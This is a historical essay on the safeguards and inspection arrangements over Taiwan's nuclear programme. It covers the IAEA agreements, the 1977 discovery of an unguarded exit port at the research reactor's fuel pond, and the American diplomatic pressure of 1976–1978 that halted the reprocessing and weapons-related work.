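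These penalties were a poor fit for Taiwan. It had no membership rights to suspend after December 1971, and the agency was already winding down technical aid to Taiwan. The agency could have reported Taiwan to the Security Council, but Beijing had a veto there. Washington could do far more by withholding fuel, which is one reason its role as guarantor mattered more here than in an ordinary transfer agreement.

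Any party can take a dispute to arbitration. If the dispute involves only two parties, each names an arbitrator and those two choose a third. If it involves all three, the panel has five members. The panel decides by majority, and its decisions bind all parties. If a party fails to name its arbitrator within thirty days, another party can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The court is part of the United Nations, which expelled Taipei's representatives in 1971, so a later request from Taipei might have put the court's president in an awkward position.

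Arbitration would not necessarily have given Taipei more time, because the Board can order its decisions to take effect immediately, before the dispute is settled.

If the trilateral agreement ended, the IAEA would keep its rights over plutonium already produced. The clause that preserves these rights does not mention reactors, other equipment or unused fuel, so the IAEA would lose its rights over them. Used fuel would in practice remain under inspection because it contains the plutonium.

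### Material and buildings that nobody listed

Everything described so far depends on somebody notifying the agency. If Taiwan had experimented with unlisted uranium in a separately equipped laboratory, which the 1971 promise did not cover, the inspectors' records would have shown no discrepancy, and Taiwan would not have broken any promise to the agency.

If Taiwan had secretly taken listed fuel to the same laboratory, it would have broken several of the agreement's rules. The plutonium remains listed wherever it goes, the laboratory belongs on the list as soon as the fuel is inside, and Taipei may not move the fuel there without the agency's acceptance. But the inspectors would have had to discover the move by noticing that fuel was missing from the reactor or the pool, because the agreement gave them no general right to search the island.

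The two cases can also happen in sequence. A government could build a reprocessing plant without American equipment, test it on unlisted material and leave it idle. It would break the agreement only when it loaded the first listed fuel rod, after most of the work was done.

India, Israel and Pakistan have the same type of agreement as Taiwan, and the IAEA acknowledges that it still does not have access to all of their nuclear facilities. Washington wanted inspectors to have more access than that in Taiwan.

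### Putting everything under the American agreement

Washington's solution was to have Taiwan include all its present and future nuclear facilities and materials under its cooperation agreement with the United States. This was one of the demands for Premier Chiang Ching-kuo listed in a State Department cable of 26 March 1977, which Burr (2007) describes in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. Taipei apparently accepted in a note of 12 April.

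This route was practical because the trilateral agreement takes its list of items from the cooperation agreement. By widening the cooperation agreement, Washington could add items to the agency's list without asking the Board to approve a new treaty with a government it no longer recognised. The demand also covered the Canadian-built TRR, whose own safeguards agreement had no guarantor.

Taipei did not carry out the undertaking quickly. On 22 December 1977, more than eight months after the note, the State Department was still stressing the need for "rapid implementation". It tied this to permission to restart the TRR, which Taipei wanted.

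Before the 1977 undertaking, an unlisted laboratory might have been legal. Afterwards it would break a promise to the United States, but it would be no easier to find, because the agency's inspectors had the same powers as before and still depended on Taipei to declare what it had.

### West Germany's request

In 1980 West German firms wanted a part in Taiwan's reactor projects, and their government wanted proper safeguards on anything they sold. IAEA officials told the Germans they could add their exports to the inventory under the trilateral agreement. West Germany was not a party to that agreement, so its diplomats took the idea to the State Department.

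The request raised a question because the 1971 text had not settled the terms on which another country could put "major new facilities" on a list meant for American goods. That August, officials from the State Department, the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency drew up an answer in a "non-paper", an unsigned note that diplomats use to set out a position informally.

According to Burr, the non-paper had these conditions:

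- The United States and Taiwan would both have to approve the addition of any German item.
- The non-proliferation assurances that Taipei had negotiated with Washington would have to apply to German items too. A draft from December 1978 had Taipei confirm, in confidence, that it considered itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and by its secret understandings with Washington since 1976.
- Bonn, Washington and Taipei would have to consider fallback safeguards, what to do with the used fuel, and how to respond to a violation.

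The fallback was a difficulty because the United States kept rights over reactors it had supplied but had none over a German one. Unless the three governments created such rights, a German reactor that came off the list might have had no inspector. The United States would also have been backing a sale that profited German firms.

Burr had no documents on West Germany's reply. But the United States later agreed to treat supplies from six countries, including Germany, as American, so the two governments evidently reached terms at some point.

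The arrangement also benefited Washington, which gained a say over other countries' nuclear sales to Taiwan in return for letting its agreement be used.

### The Additional Protocol by letter

Both changes added to the list, but neither helped inspectors look for things Taipei had left off it. The 1998 letters did, by bringing in the measures of the Additional Protocol.

Under the model protocol, a government has to describe much more than its nuclear material. It must cover every building on a nuclear site, including those that hold no nuclear material, as well as research related to the fuel cycle and the manufacture of certain specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit these places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the same site. They can wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium. The host may arrange the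 visit to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

These rules make it much harder to keep a hot cell hidden. Taipei would have to declare the building even if it were empty, and inspectors could check whether its description was true. Dust can also show that someone handled plutonium in a room months or years earlier, even after the equipment is gone. Inspectors still cannot search wherever they like, and they need some reason to choose one unmarked building over another.

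Taiwan accepted early, in a letter of 26 June 1998. Of the protocols in force at the end of 2023, only Australia's had taken effect before the letter, according to the IAEA's list. China's followed in March 2002 and the United States' in January 2009.

The Nuclear Safety Commission, Taiwan's regulator, describes a working relationship that now includes routine and unannounced inspections, "transparency visits" and cooperation on the control of strategic high-tech goods. Unannounced inspections are useful because the operator has to keep the site in order all the time.

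An exchange of letters is a weaker commitment than a ratified protocol, and Iran has shown that a government can abandon a protocol it hasn't ratified. Iran applied its protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. In June 2022 it had the IAEA remove the monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA says it has lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Taiwan has much more to lose from stopping, because its access to American fuel and equipment depends on safeguards, but the IAEA itself could do little to hold Taipei to a letter.

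### What inspectors check now

For 2023, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 74 states, and a footnote extends the finding to Taiwan. This finding, called the broader conclusion, is the best the agency gives. The agency can reach it only if it finds no sign that anyone has diverted declared material, misused a declared facility or done secret nuclear work anywhere in the country. It compares the government's reports with its own inspections, open sources and information from third parties.

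The agency says it draws the broader conclusion only for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Taiwan formally has neither, but the agency still draws the conclusion for Taiwan because its whole nuclear programme is open to inspection in practice, through the American agreement and the letters of 1998. India, by contrast, has an item-specific agreement and a protocol in force, but the agency's finding for India covers only the items under safeguards.

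The same footnote appears in several other places in the 2023 statement. It shows that Taiwan submits its protocol declarations with the agency's software, as 85 states did that year. It also shows that Taiwan is under integrated safeguards, which means the agency inspects declared sites less often because it is more confident that there is no undeclared nuclear work. Inspecting less often makes sense as long as that confidence is justified, since a diversion would have to begin at the sites that now get fewer visits.

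The IAEA decides where to concentrate its effort by estimating how long each possible route to weapons material would take. It counts a route of two years or less as near term and one of five years or more as long term, and gives more attention to short routes and sensitive materials. Experts from member states have helped it define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing a significant quantity of material. Taiwan has no declared enrichment or reprocessing plant, so the most likely route there would combine used fuel from storage with a hidden reprocessing plant. Inspectors can watch for missing fuel by checking what is in storage, and for a hidden plant by using declarations, visits, samples and satellite images.

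For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, including Morocco for the first time. The EU (2026) gave the same total for 2025 in a statement to the Board. Because the agency leaves Taiwan out of its count of states, these more recent totals do not show whether Taiwan has kept the conclusion.

Taiwan closed its last working power reactor, at Maanshan in the south, in May 2025. The closure removed the island's main source of new plutonium, but the IAEA still inspects the plants because it applies safeguards to a closed facility until it confirms that the facility is "decommissioned for safeguards purposes". If Taiwan restarted a reactor, deliveries of fresh fuel would resume, along with the joint notices from both sides.

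Most of the material left for inspectors to check is used fuel from more than four decades of nuclear power. They have to confirm that it is still where Taiwan says it is, which is simpler than following fuel through a working reactor. But the fuel's radioactivity fades over the decades while nearly all of its plutonium remains, so it becomes easier to handle and reprocess.

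## Inspecting the research reactor and finding undeclared work

IAEA inspectors at the TRR had to keep track of a few hundred fuel elements, the rods of natural uranium that powered the reactor. New elements went into the core, and used ones went into a pond, where water cooled them and shielded people from their radiation. Anyone who wanted plutonium would probably take used elements from the pond.

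If the records showed that 60 elements had left the core, the inspectors had to find all 60 in the pond or account for the rest elsewhere. An operator could defeat a simple count by leaving dummies in place of real elements, so inspectors also needed to measure the fuel's radiation. Between visits, cameras and seals covered only the exits that the inspectors knew about.

Washington proposed a fuller safeguards routine in December 1977, when the reactor was idle and Taipei wanted to restart it. Under the terms in the State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977), the IAEA would measure the fuel in the pond, watch every transfer to dry storage and seal each storage place. Taiwan would move fuel often enough to keep no more than about 50 elements, a quarter of the core, in the pond. Censors removed the passage on safeguards at the reactor itself.

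The stock of used fuel was small enough to check piece by piece. In April 1978 American and Canadian officials were discussing the return of 470 elements, a little over two full cores, according to the State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program*.

### How much plutonium the reactor could make

A reactor's plutonium output depends mainly on how much heat it produces. As a rule of thumb, a reactor that runs on natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, meaning one megawatt of heat for one day. At full power for a whole year, the TRR would have made:

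40 megawatts × 365 days × 1 gram per megawatt-day = 14,600 grams, or 14.6 kilograms

Running at full power all year, the reactor could produce about 1.8 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms of plutonium, reaching 8 kilograms in 200 days. But reactors stop for refuelling and repairs, and 250 days at full power would give 10 kilograms. The Romanian telegram of 1972 overstated the reactor's power fifteenfold, but its estimate of 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year was about right.

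The same arithmetic explains the proposed limit on the pond. After a year at full power, each of the core's roughly 200 elements would contain about 73 grams of plutonium. A significant quantity would require about 110 elements, and the pond would hold only 50.

In November 1972, before the reactor started, the CIA's Office of National Estimates had similarly judged that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, according to Burr. The analysts thought Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a nuclear device, but was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. They doubted that it would go on to test or stockpile weapons, because that might provoke Beijing and alienate Japan and the United States.

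INER was building a "hot lab", a small reprocessing facility, to separate plutonium. In February 1973 the American embassy estimated its output at a few grams a year. A month later Victor Cheng, secretary-general of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, gave American officials a figure of about 300 grams a year. Even at that rate, the lab would have needed almost 27 years to separate 8 kilograms. Chemists could learn to reprocess fuel there, but a weapons programme would have required a larger plant.

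INER's fuel supply was another problem for the inspectors because, as Burr notes, Taiwan had a plant that could make twice as much uranium fuel as the reactor needed. In principle, an operator could run extra, unrecorded fuel elements through the reactor and remove them later, and the inspectors' count would still match the records.

The embassy's report of February 1973 raised suspicions about the reactor's purpose. The reactor was "considered a military secret", and an admiral who was deputy director of CSIST controlled it directly. It was supposedly for research but had no research programme, as both Chinese and foreign observers had remarked. Inspectors could check where the fuel was, but not why Taiwan wanted the reactor. That April, State Department scientists wrote of the "difficulty of negative proofs", since a lack of hard evidence did not show that Taiwan had no weapons plans.

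### Rometsch's suspicions

Rudolf Rometsch, the IAEA's Inspector General, was already worried in 1972, when he told the American mission in Vienna that Taiwan was negotiating with the French company Saint-Gobain for a pilot separation plant. According to the State Department's *Nuclear Safeguards in ROC* (1972), he raised this with Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French governor on the IAEA's Board, who promised to advise the supplier to end the talks. That satisfied Rometsch, who decided the next inspection in Taiwan could wait until October.

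Rometsch had learned of the plan from his own contacts, not from an inspection. The American mission believed him and doubted that the existing agreements would cover the plant's output. It expected Taiwan to use fuel from the Canadian reactor, where the United States had no inspection rights to fall back on. It was also unsure that the agreements would survive a member's challenge at the Board.

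In the summer of 1976 Rometsch inspected the TRR and related facilities. According to Burr, he made discoveries that raised concern about secret reprocessing at INER, but Burr does not say what they were. Rometsch also spoke to Edward Schumacher, a reporter for *The Washington Post*. When American diplomats asked him about the interview, Rometsch said he had suggested that reprocessing could eventually take place at a Taiwanese pilot plant, not that it was already happening. The newspaper ran the story under the headline "Taiwan Seen Reprocessing Nuclear Fuel".

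On 30 August, two officials of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told members of Congress that the press gave a definite impression of illegal reprocessing but that the evidence "was not so clear" (Malone 1976, *Briefing on Taiwanese Reprocessing*). Part of the evidence came from krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when used fuel is cut up and dissolved. The officials expected to spend the next couple of months cross-checking the evidence, and they were still waiting for the results of the latest IAEA inspection.

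By early September the State Department had what it considered "conclusive evidence" of a secret programme at INER to acquire reprocessing technology. The evidence that anyone had already reprocessed fuel was much weaker. IAEA visits that year led to suspicions that INER had diverted fuel rods, but Burr concluded in 1999 that it remained unclear what had happened.

### The American team of January 1977

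Taipei's promises in the autumn of 1976 did not satisfy the State Department, which sent a team of government experts the following January. A few weeks before the visit, the department learned that INER had been in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology. The team inspected INER's facilities and explained that Washington was becoming stricter about some kinds of nuclear research. According to the embassy's cable, INER's leaders then "sat in deep silence for several minutes".

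The team concluded that much of INER's work had "far greater relevance to a nuclear explosive research program" than to nuclear power. Burr infers that the team's report dealt with heavy water production and the hot lab. Neither would have been much use to Taiwan's planned power stations, which were to run on low-enriched uranium, mostly from the United States. Leonard Unger, the American ambassador, thought the report confirmed that INER was carrying out an apparent government decision to acquire the means to make a nuclear explosive.

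This was a judgement about the pattern of INER's research. The team did not report finding a weapon or missing plutonium, and INER could have given a civilian explanation for many of the individual projects. No IAEA inspector was responsible for assessing whether a country's research made sense for its power stations.

### The exit port at the fuel pond

The most worrying discovery at the reactor was an exit port at the fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. Washington learned of it through a conversation in Tokyo, which the American embassy there reported on 8 March 1977. Joerg Menzel, an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency official who had been on the January team, spoke with someone who had visited the TRR and found the port. The State Department later removed this person's name from the record, but Burr thinks the person was most likely an IAEA inspector.

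An operator could have taken fuel out through the port without passing the agency's cameras or seals. The inspectors had not found that anyone had done so.

Burr (2007) writes in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* that the port was secret and that Taiwanese officials apparently tried to conceal it from the IAEA. Concealment would be more serious than inspectors overlooking the port, because a port at a fuel pond could have an innocent use, such as moving equipment. The declassified evidence is thin because the cable is censored and passes on one person's account. David Albright and Corey Gay had already reported the discovery in *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1998.

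The lack of any proven diversion is only partly reassuring. Inspectors should have found a gap or a dummy if someone had removed recorded fuel, but they might have found nothing if the fuel was unrecorded. In *The Annual Report for 1978* (1979), the IAEA gave its general finding that, as in previous years, it had detected no discrepancy pointing to the diversion of a significant amount of material.

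Later research has not established that fuel went missing either. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997), a summary of Albright and Gay's article, describes secret efforts to produce plutonium and turn it into metal, a form with few civilian uses. The institute's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2018 book by Albright and Andrea Stricker, describes repeated secret attempts to gain the ability to separate plutonium from the TRR's fuel. Neither summary mentions a confirmed diversion from the reactor.

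Taiwan probably did separate some plutonium on a small scale. In October 2004 the Associated Press cited unnamed diplomats who said that preliminary IAEA samples pointed to plutonium separation experiments until about the mid-1980s. Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council called the report misleading. Its vice chairman told the Taipei Times (2004) that scientists had studied plutonium's chemistry decades earlier because they thought a mixture of uranium and plutonium might fuel power stations.

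Such experiments would not contradict the IAEA's finding for 1978. The hot lab's highest estimated output, 300 grams a year, is less than 4 per cent of a significant quantity. The experimenters also may not have needed fuel from the TRR, because the United States had supplied Taiwan with a small amount of separated plutonium for experiments.

The port and other signs of deception at the reactor led Washington to demand that Taiwan stop the TRR and reorganise INER's research. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Taipei accepted in April 1977 with only one minor reservation, about notifying the IAEA that the reactor had stopped.

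### Why the inspectors missed things

The IAEA's inspectors blamed a "lack of ROC cooperation" for the unguarded port and defended the safeguards. They had an interest in this explanation, since the alternative was that they had overlooked a way out of the fuel pond. But Albright and Gay's finding that Taiwan volunteered little about its plutonium facilities supports their explanation. It is also hard to reconcile with Cheng's assurance to American officials in March 1973 that Taipei did not keep "any nuclear secrets from its friends".

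Even so, Taiwan's behaviour does not entirely excuse the inspectors. Safeguards are meant to catch an operator who may be hiding something, so they have to work without the operator's help. An IAEA inspector had walked through the reactor building in October 1972, before it was finished. The reactor had been running for almost four years when Menzel heard about the port. The agency later installed more cameras at the TRR, examined its used fuel and took steps to inspect all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities. It could presumably have done at least some of this earlier.

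The IAEA may have had political reasons not to press for more visits to the reactor. American officials warned in 1972 and 1973 that a reprocessing plant in Taiwan would need constant, conspicuous inspection, which could force the agency to cut its contacts with the island. The agency depended on keeping a low profile, but no declassified document shows that it held back for this reason.

Concern about weak inspections extended beyond Taiwan. By May 1978, an American working group that included the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, had drafted an action plan on how the IAEA carried out its safeguards and intended to review the plan every year.

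The narrow scope of Taiwan's agreements does little to explain the exit port, because the Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR) and its fuel were under safeguards from the start. The scope matters more for laboratories that had no listed material. Even a comprehensive agreement would not have revealed a conversation with a Dutch company.

The evidence on the port points to both poor cooperation and weak inspection. It does not show how much each contributed, partly because nobody has established when the port was built or whether INER ever declared it.

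### What American teams could do

American teams could look beyond nuclear material and ask what a project was for, and they arrived with intelligence from embassies and other sources. The summary of Albright and Stricker's book suggests that these sources included at least one unidentified spy in the 1970s, in addition to the better-known informant of the 1980s. The restart terms of December 1977 also stated that the United States would continue to have "unlimited access to all ROC nuclear facilities on a continuing basis", while the IAEA had no comparable right.

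The Americans used this position to review INER's research project by project. The State Department accepted most of the programme that INER's director had presented in June 1977, but it singled out two activities:

- INER could not chemically analyse samples of used fuel until the two governments had agreed on how to distinguish such analysis from reprocessing.
- INER could continue with paper studies of a heavy-water reactor, but could not go further until both sides had agreed on a design that was easier to safeguard and less useful for weapons.

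The department also understood that INER had stopped separating americium, another radioactive metal, from plutonium. An inspector checking INER's fuel records would have had no reason to object to a reactor design on paper.

In the summer of 1978 an American team visited CSIST, the military institute next door, against the wishes of its director, General Tang. The team found signs of a possible secret enrichment programme. In a letter to Taiwan's president that September, the State Department named research on laser isotope separation, which uses lasers to separate out uranium-235, but acknowledged that Taiwan might not have known before the visit whether such work was acceptable.

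American access also had limits, and the team could not rule out similar work elsewhere. A State Department intelligence briefing from about September 1978 found no evidence of a weapons programme or an attempt to make material for one, but it recommended close scrutiny of some of INER's projects. The American findings were secret and came from Taiwan's protector and main nuclear supplier. Other governments could not check them, whereas the IAEA reported to a Board on which many countries sat.

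Premier Chiang Ching-kuo had offered the Americans even closer access in October 1976, proposing that American scientists live in Taiwan at his government's expense and "work anywhere in the nuclear field". Unger advised against it, partly because their presence could imply "dissatisfaction" with the IAEA's inspectors. The American mission in Vienna had doubted in 1972 that the safeguards agreements would survive a challenge at the Board, and a public sign of American distrust of the inspections would have given opponents an argument.

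Unger preferred periodic visits by expert teams, which could look at the same facilities without appearing to replace the agency. Chiang, by then president, repeated his offer in September 1978. Unger considered it useful, but censors removed most of his reasoning. The visits continued after the United States broke off diplomatic relations. In May 1979 another team found INER's staff "highly cooperative" and apparently saw no research that raised weapons concerns.

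## Using American pressure to stop the work, 1976–1978

When American officials suspected weapons research in Taiwan, they privately made formal demands (démarches) to its leaders, in September 1976, March 1977 and September 1978. Taipei accepted the demands and promised more each time. But Washington had new grounds for suspicion within four months of the first promise and within sixteen months of the second.

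Taipei closed the hot lab and stopped the TRR at INER in the spring of 1977, then restarted the reactor in 1978 on American conditions. Some histories date the closures to 1976, but Taipei only made a promise that year.

### The warning of 1973

The Americans had raised reprocessing before. In March 1973 an American official thanked Victor Cheng, a senior official at Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, for his government's decision not to buy a pilot reprocessing plant. According to a State Department cable, Cheng replied that he had first heard of the plant when Americans asked him about it in Washington the previous December. He said he learned after returning to Taipei that a laboratory director had priced one in Europe for a budget proposal.

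On 12 October, Washington learned that Taipei had been in touch with Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. Roger Sullivan, who handled Taiwan at the State Department, worried that Taipei was not taking American protests seriously, and he wanted a firmer line. In November a study team of American officials visited Taiwan and met the foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan. As Burr recounts, the team told Shen it had picked up hints that some people in his government saw reprocessing as a way to "keep open military option". It warned that Taiwan risked losing American nuclear cooperation unless it removed all doubt about its aims.

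Shen answered that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of acquiring a plant. William Gleysteen, the embassy's deputy chief and a member of the team, would not rule out someone in Taiwan pushing the country towards weapons work. He advised Washington to go straight to Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Chiang Kai-shek, if anything suspicious came up again.

Taiwan had little civilian reason to reprocess fuel. According to the State Department's *ROC Nuclear Development Program*, a cable from before the events of 1976, Taiwan's first nuclear power plant was not due to start until 1977. Taiwan would not have significant amounts of used fuel until the mid-1980s.

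### The promise of September 1976

In July and August 1976, American embassies reported signs that Taiwan was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant. Ambassador Unger told the vice foreign minister, Frederick Chien, that national reprocessing plants carried an unacceptable risk of spreading nuclear weapons. When the American press reported the story, Shen complained of "wild reports". He denied that Taiwan would build weapons but, in Burr's reading, carefully hedged his statements about reprocessing.

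Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then approved a démarche to insist that "no reprocessing take place on Taiwan". Unger delivered it at the Foreign Ministry, where Shen said he could not answer before consulting the "supreme authority", meaning Chiang. The State Department told Unger not to express satisfaction with any assurances, because it intended to keep watching.

On 12 September Taipei replied in a note that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". This went further than Shen's 1973 assurance, which had mainly concerned buying a plant. Unger also pressed Chiang in person. By Burr's account, Chiang tried to blur the issue but finally promised to "discontinue" work towards a pilot plant. A few days later, he and his cabinet declared publicly that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons or obtain reprocessing technology.

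George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, testified in secret to senators about the case. They seemed satisfied with the State Department's handling of it, and Senator Clifford Case remarked that "we've ridden the ROC quite hard on this one". But Taipei had not yet closed anything, and its promise was open to interpretation. More than a year later, the two governments still had not agreed on where chemical analysis of used fuel ended and reprocessing began.

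In January 1977 Kissinger had Unger protest again, over INER's contacts with the Dutch company. This time Unger went to Chien, who seemed "bewildered" and promised to look into it.

### The closures of 1977

After the January inspection and the discovery of the exit port at the fuel pond, the new Carter administration wanted more than another pledge. Chiang had also said that Taiwan could make nuclear weapons but did not intend to. Unger raised the remark in early March with the minister Chou Shu-k'ai, who reported within days that Chiang saw no need to say more about it.

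On 26 March the State Department sent Unger a detailed script for a meeting with Chiang. Burr lists these demands, among others:

- Taiwan would place all its nuclear facilities and materials, present and future, under its cooperation agreement with the United States.
- It would end all work on making or treating nuclear fuel that involved weapons-usable material or could lead to it. This ruled out developing enrichment or heavy water production.
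- It would suspend the TRR.
- It would transfer all its plutonium to the United States.
- It would avoid any other work that had a use in nuclear explosives, after consulting the United States about what that included.

The department even drafted the reply it wanted from Chiang. Unger asked what he should say if Chiang wanted to see the evidence against INER, but Burr did not have the department's answer.

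Unger read the demands to Chiang on 28 March and left a formal note. Chien then asked about the status of the proposed exchange of notes. Washington replied that it would be "a formal agreement" between the two governments, according to the State Department. In 1976 Taipei had only made declarations about its own conduct, but now it was committing to the United States to take specific steps. Taipei accepted the demands on 12 April, and its only reservation was about notifying the IAEA. On 29 April Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told the president that INER had orders to end its heavy-water reactor project and close the hot lab, and Carter wrote "Good" in the margin.

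The two governments kept the agreement secret. Even at INER, only a few officials knew that "routine maintenance" was a cover story for the reactor's shutdown. Cheng wanted to restart the reactor once there was a plan for the used fuel, because a long stoppage would make the rest of the staff suspicious.

In May, Unger judged that Taiwan's leaders had made an "honest, albeit reluctant, effort to comply". They had closed the hot lab, suspended the TRR and ended a reprocessing deal with a company that Burr calls Coprimo, presumably the Dutch one. Unger had also heard rumours of discontent among Taiwan's nuclear leaders and wanted to strengthen the moderates. He urged Washington to give Cheng every consideration when he visited to discuss the licence for Taiwan's first nuclear power reactor.

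An American technical team arrived soon afterwards to discuss dismantling the hot lab and disposing of the plutonium. The team found Taiwan's officials very keen to show they were complying. The embassy still warned against complacency, because Taiwan's fears for its security would continue to give some people an argument for nuclear weapons.

### Restarting the reactor

In December 1977 the State Department offered to let the TRR run again. The offer required tighter safeguards and limits on research, and it also set terms for the fuel. Taiwan would ship all used fuel to a site the United States chose, and pay for the preparation and transport. INER would help develop a fuel enriched to about 20 per cent uranium-235. If the fuel proved practical, Taiwan would convert the reactor to run on it. Until then, the TRR could use natural uranium for up to two years, but only as much as it needed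 for agreed research and making radioactive isotopes.

Enriched fuel contains less uranium-238 than natural uranium, so a reactor converted to use it would make less plutonium. Conversion would also give Washington leverage over the reactor, because Taiwan could make its own natural uranium fuel but would get enriched fuel from the United States under export licences.

Unger reported that the proposal was "well received", and the reactor restarted sometime in 1978. Work on its fuel went much more slowly. Canada had supplied the original fuel and, after India used a Canadian-supplied reactor for its 1974 nuclear test, wanted to limit its exposure to any misuse. In April 1978, Canada agreed to pay for transporting the 470 used elements. By September, the United States had agreed to take them instead of Canada, as originally planned. Two years later, however, Canada was promising only to look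 for the transport money.

Conversion met similar delays. According to the State Department's chronology, the US government's Argonne National Laboratory finished a conversion plan in June 1980. INER criticised it that October and proposed a partial conversion. Taiwan first agreed to a work plan in writing in June 1982. An American team returned in September to check progress on conversion and did not raise the used fuel.

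By then the two years of interim operation were long over. Each year of delay could add about 10 kilograms of plutonium to the fuel, so the delay helped anyone in Taiwan who wanted to keep a weapons option, whether or not INER intended it to.

### Vance's letter of September 1978

Around March 1978, an American official wrote of "lingering suspicion" that bomb-related work was continuing in Taiwan, though it was unclear whether anyone intended it for a bomb. The signs of enrichment research seen during the visit to CSIST that summer added to the suspicion. The visit also showed that Chiang's promises had not settled the matter inside Taiwan, because General Tang, who ran the institute, did not support the government's statements against nuclear weapons work.

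Washington raised the matter at a higher level this time. The State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) contains a letter from Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to Chiang, who had become president that May. Vance accepted that nobody had deliberately evaded the 1977 agreement, but wrote that the laser research had raised "the most serious doubts" about continuing nuclear exports, including a pending licence for more power reactors. He warned that the consequences of another such case "would be drastic".

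Unger also had talking points to read out, which quote the third clause of the secret agreement, where Taiwan promised to end all fuel-cycle activities "involving or leading to weapons-useable materials", such as separating plutonium and developing enrichment capabilities. The wording left room for argument over when research becomes a capability. A scientist testing lasers on a small scale could say that he was not enriching uranium and had no plans for a plant.

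The State Department argued that the clause covered any activity leading to a capability, as well as actual production. It conceded that some laser work might fall in a "grey area" but still asked Taiwan to stop all laser isotope separation work. It also wanted assurances for every facility in Taiwan, and for any enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work done abroad.

The talking points also included a complaint about INER. Its current research appeared to comply with the agreement, but fifteen months after the exchange of notes, INER had still not repurposed the laboratory designed to make plutonium metal.

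Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang said the United States should take his word. He complained that Taiwan's vulnerability and its "unique relationship" with the United States let Washington treat it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He refused to discuss the letter and wanted future nuclear matters to go to the Foreign Ministry.

Within a week he gave Washington most of what it wanted. He assured Vance that his government was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, and that the work at CSIST had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. He also declared that his government had no intention "to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device". The words "a nuclear device" mattered because India had called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, and a promise about weapons alone might have left Taiwan free to test a device and call it peaceful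 too.

A State Department intelligence briefing called the reply "highly reassuring". Sometime that year, however, the American embassy concluded that Taiwan was keeping the weapons "option open", according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University.

### What Washington could withhold

The United States' most usable threat was to stop nuclear exports to Taiwan. The island was building power reactors that depended on American fuel, and exporting either the reactors or the fuel required an American licence. The NRC issued the licences, but the State Department could withdraw its support for an application. Stopping exports would have hurt Taiwan's electricity supply without weakening its defences, so Washington could threaten to do so without seeming to abandon an ally.

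Congress added to this threat with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed in March 1978. Burr calls the act a "club" because it let the executive branch suspend nuclear exports to a government that had violated IAEA safeguards or its cooperation agreement with the United States. Vance did not accuse Taiwan of a violation, but the department warned in the talking points that more uncertainty might make it "impossible" to keep supporting export licences. Chiang could not easily dismiss this as a bluff, because the law might force Washington to act even if it preferred not to.

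Taiwan also depended on the United States for arms and, under a 1954 treaty, for its defence. In his letter, Vance did not threaten to withdraw either, and wrote of his "deep interest" in the country's security. Chiang could work out that a serious quarrel might put both at risk. Unreleased documents may contain blunter threats. According to the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification*, an appeals panel upheld the secrecy of six documents on US–Taiwan nuclear relations in 1978, and even their titles remain classified.

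Canada had much less influence because it had already delivered the reactor and Taiwan did not need Canadian fuel to run it. Canada could help remove the used fuel and advise on conversion, but it probably could not have stopped the TRR on its own.

The Americans also used export licences as a reward. In June 1980 the American Institute in Taiwan saw an advantage in letting INER import a type of reactor fuel, because this would encourage INER to work on the state power company's needs.

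### Why the pressure worked

Burr argues that American pressure worked mainly because Taiwan depended on the United States for its security. Washington could send in inspection teams and make demands of Taiwan's leaders that it could not make of India or Pakistan, which both continued their nuclear work. South Korea, another ally that relied on American protection, also gave way. *Nuclear U Turns*, an article comparing the two allies, attributes both reversals to "tremendous American pressure".

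Burr adds that Chiang ruled an authoritarian state, so he could change nuclear policy without regard to public opinion. Because the Americans kept their campaign secret, he could also give way without public humiliation. These conditions probably made concessions easier, but they cannot have been decisive. Pakistan's military rulers, who took power in July 1977, kept their nuclear programme. They had less to lose from a break with Washington.

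Burr mentions two other influences that are harder to measure. Chiang may have feared provoking Beijing, and there was a broad international consensus against reprocessing, though it did not stop European companies from discussing plants with Taiwan.

### Why it did not last

Under American pressure, Taiwan gave up the reprocessing deals and the hot lab, but it began another reprocessing plant in the 1980s. The Taipei Times (2007) was therefore only partly right when it reported, on the release of the cables, that the pressure had "paid off" and that Taiwan had abandoned its plans. Burr judges that even the approaches to Chiang had "incomplete success".

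According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the 1977 agreement forced only a temporary halt to secret weapons work. The Institute says the agreement had ambiguities that Taiwan could interpret in its own favour, and that it failed on a technical level to stop the programme. The agreement did help establish a norm against acquiring the means to make weapons, and it led Taiwan to ban nuclear research in military programmes and secret military research in nuclear ones. These bans addressed a weakness, since an admiral from CSIST had controlled the TRR.

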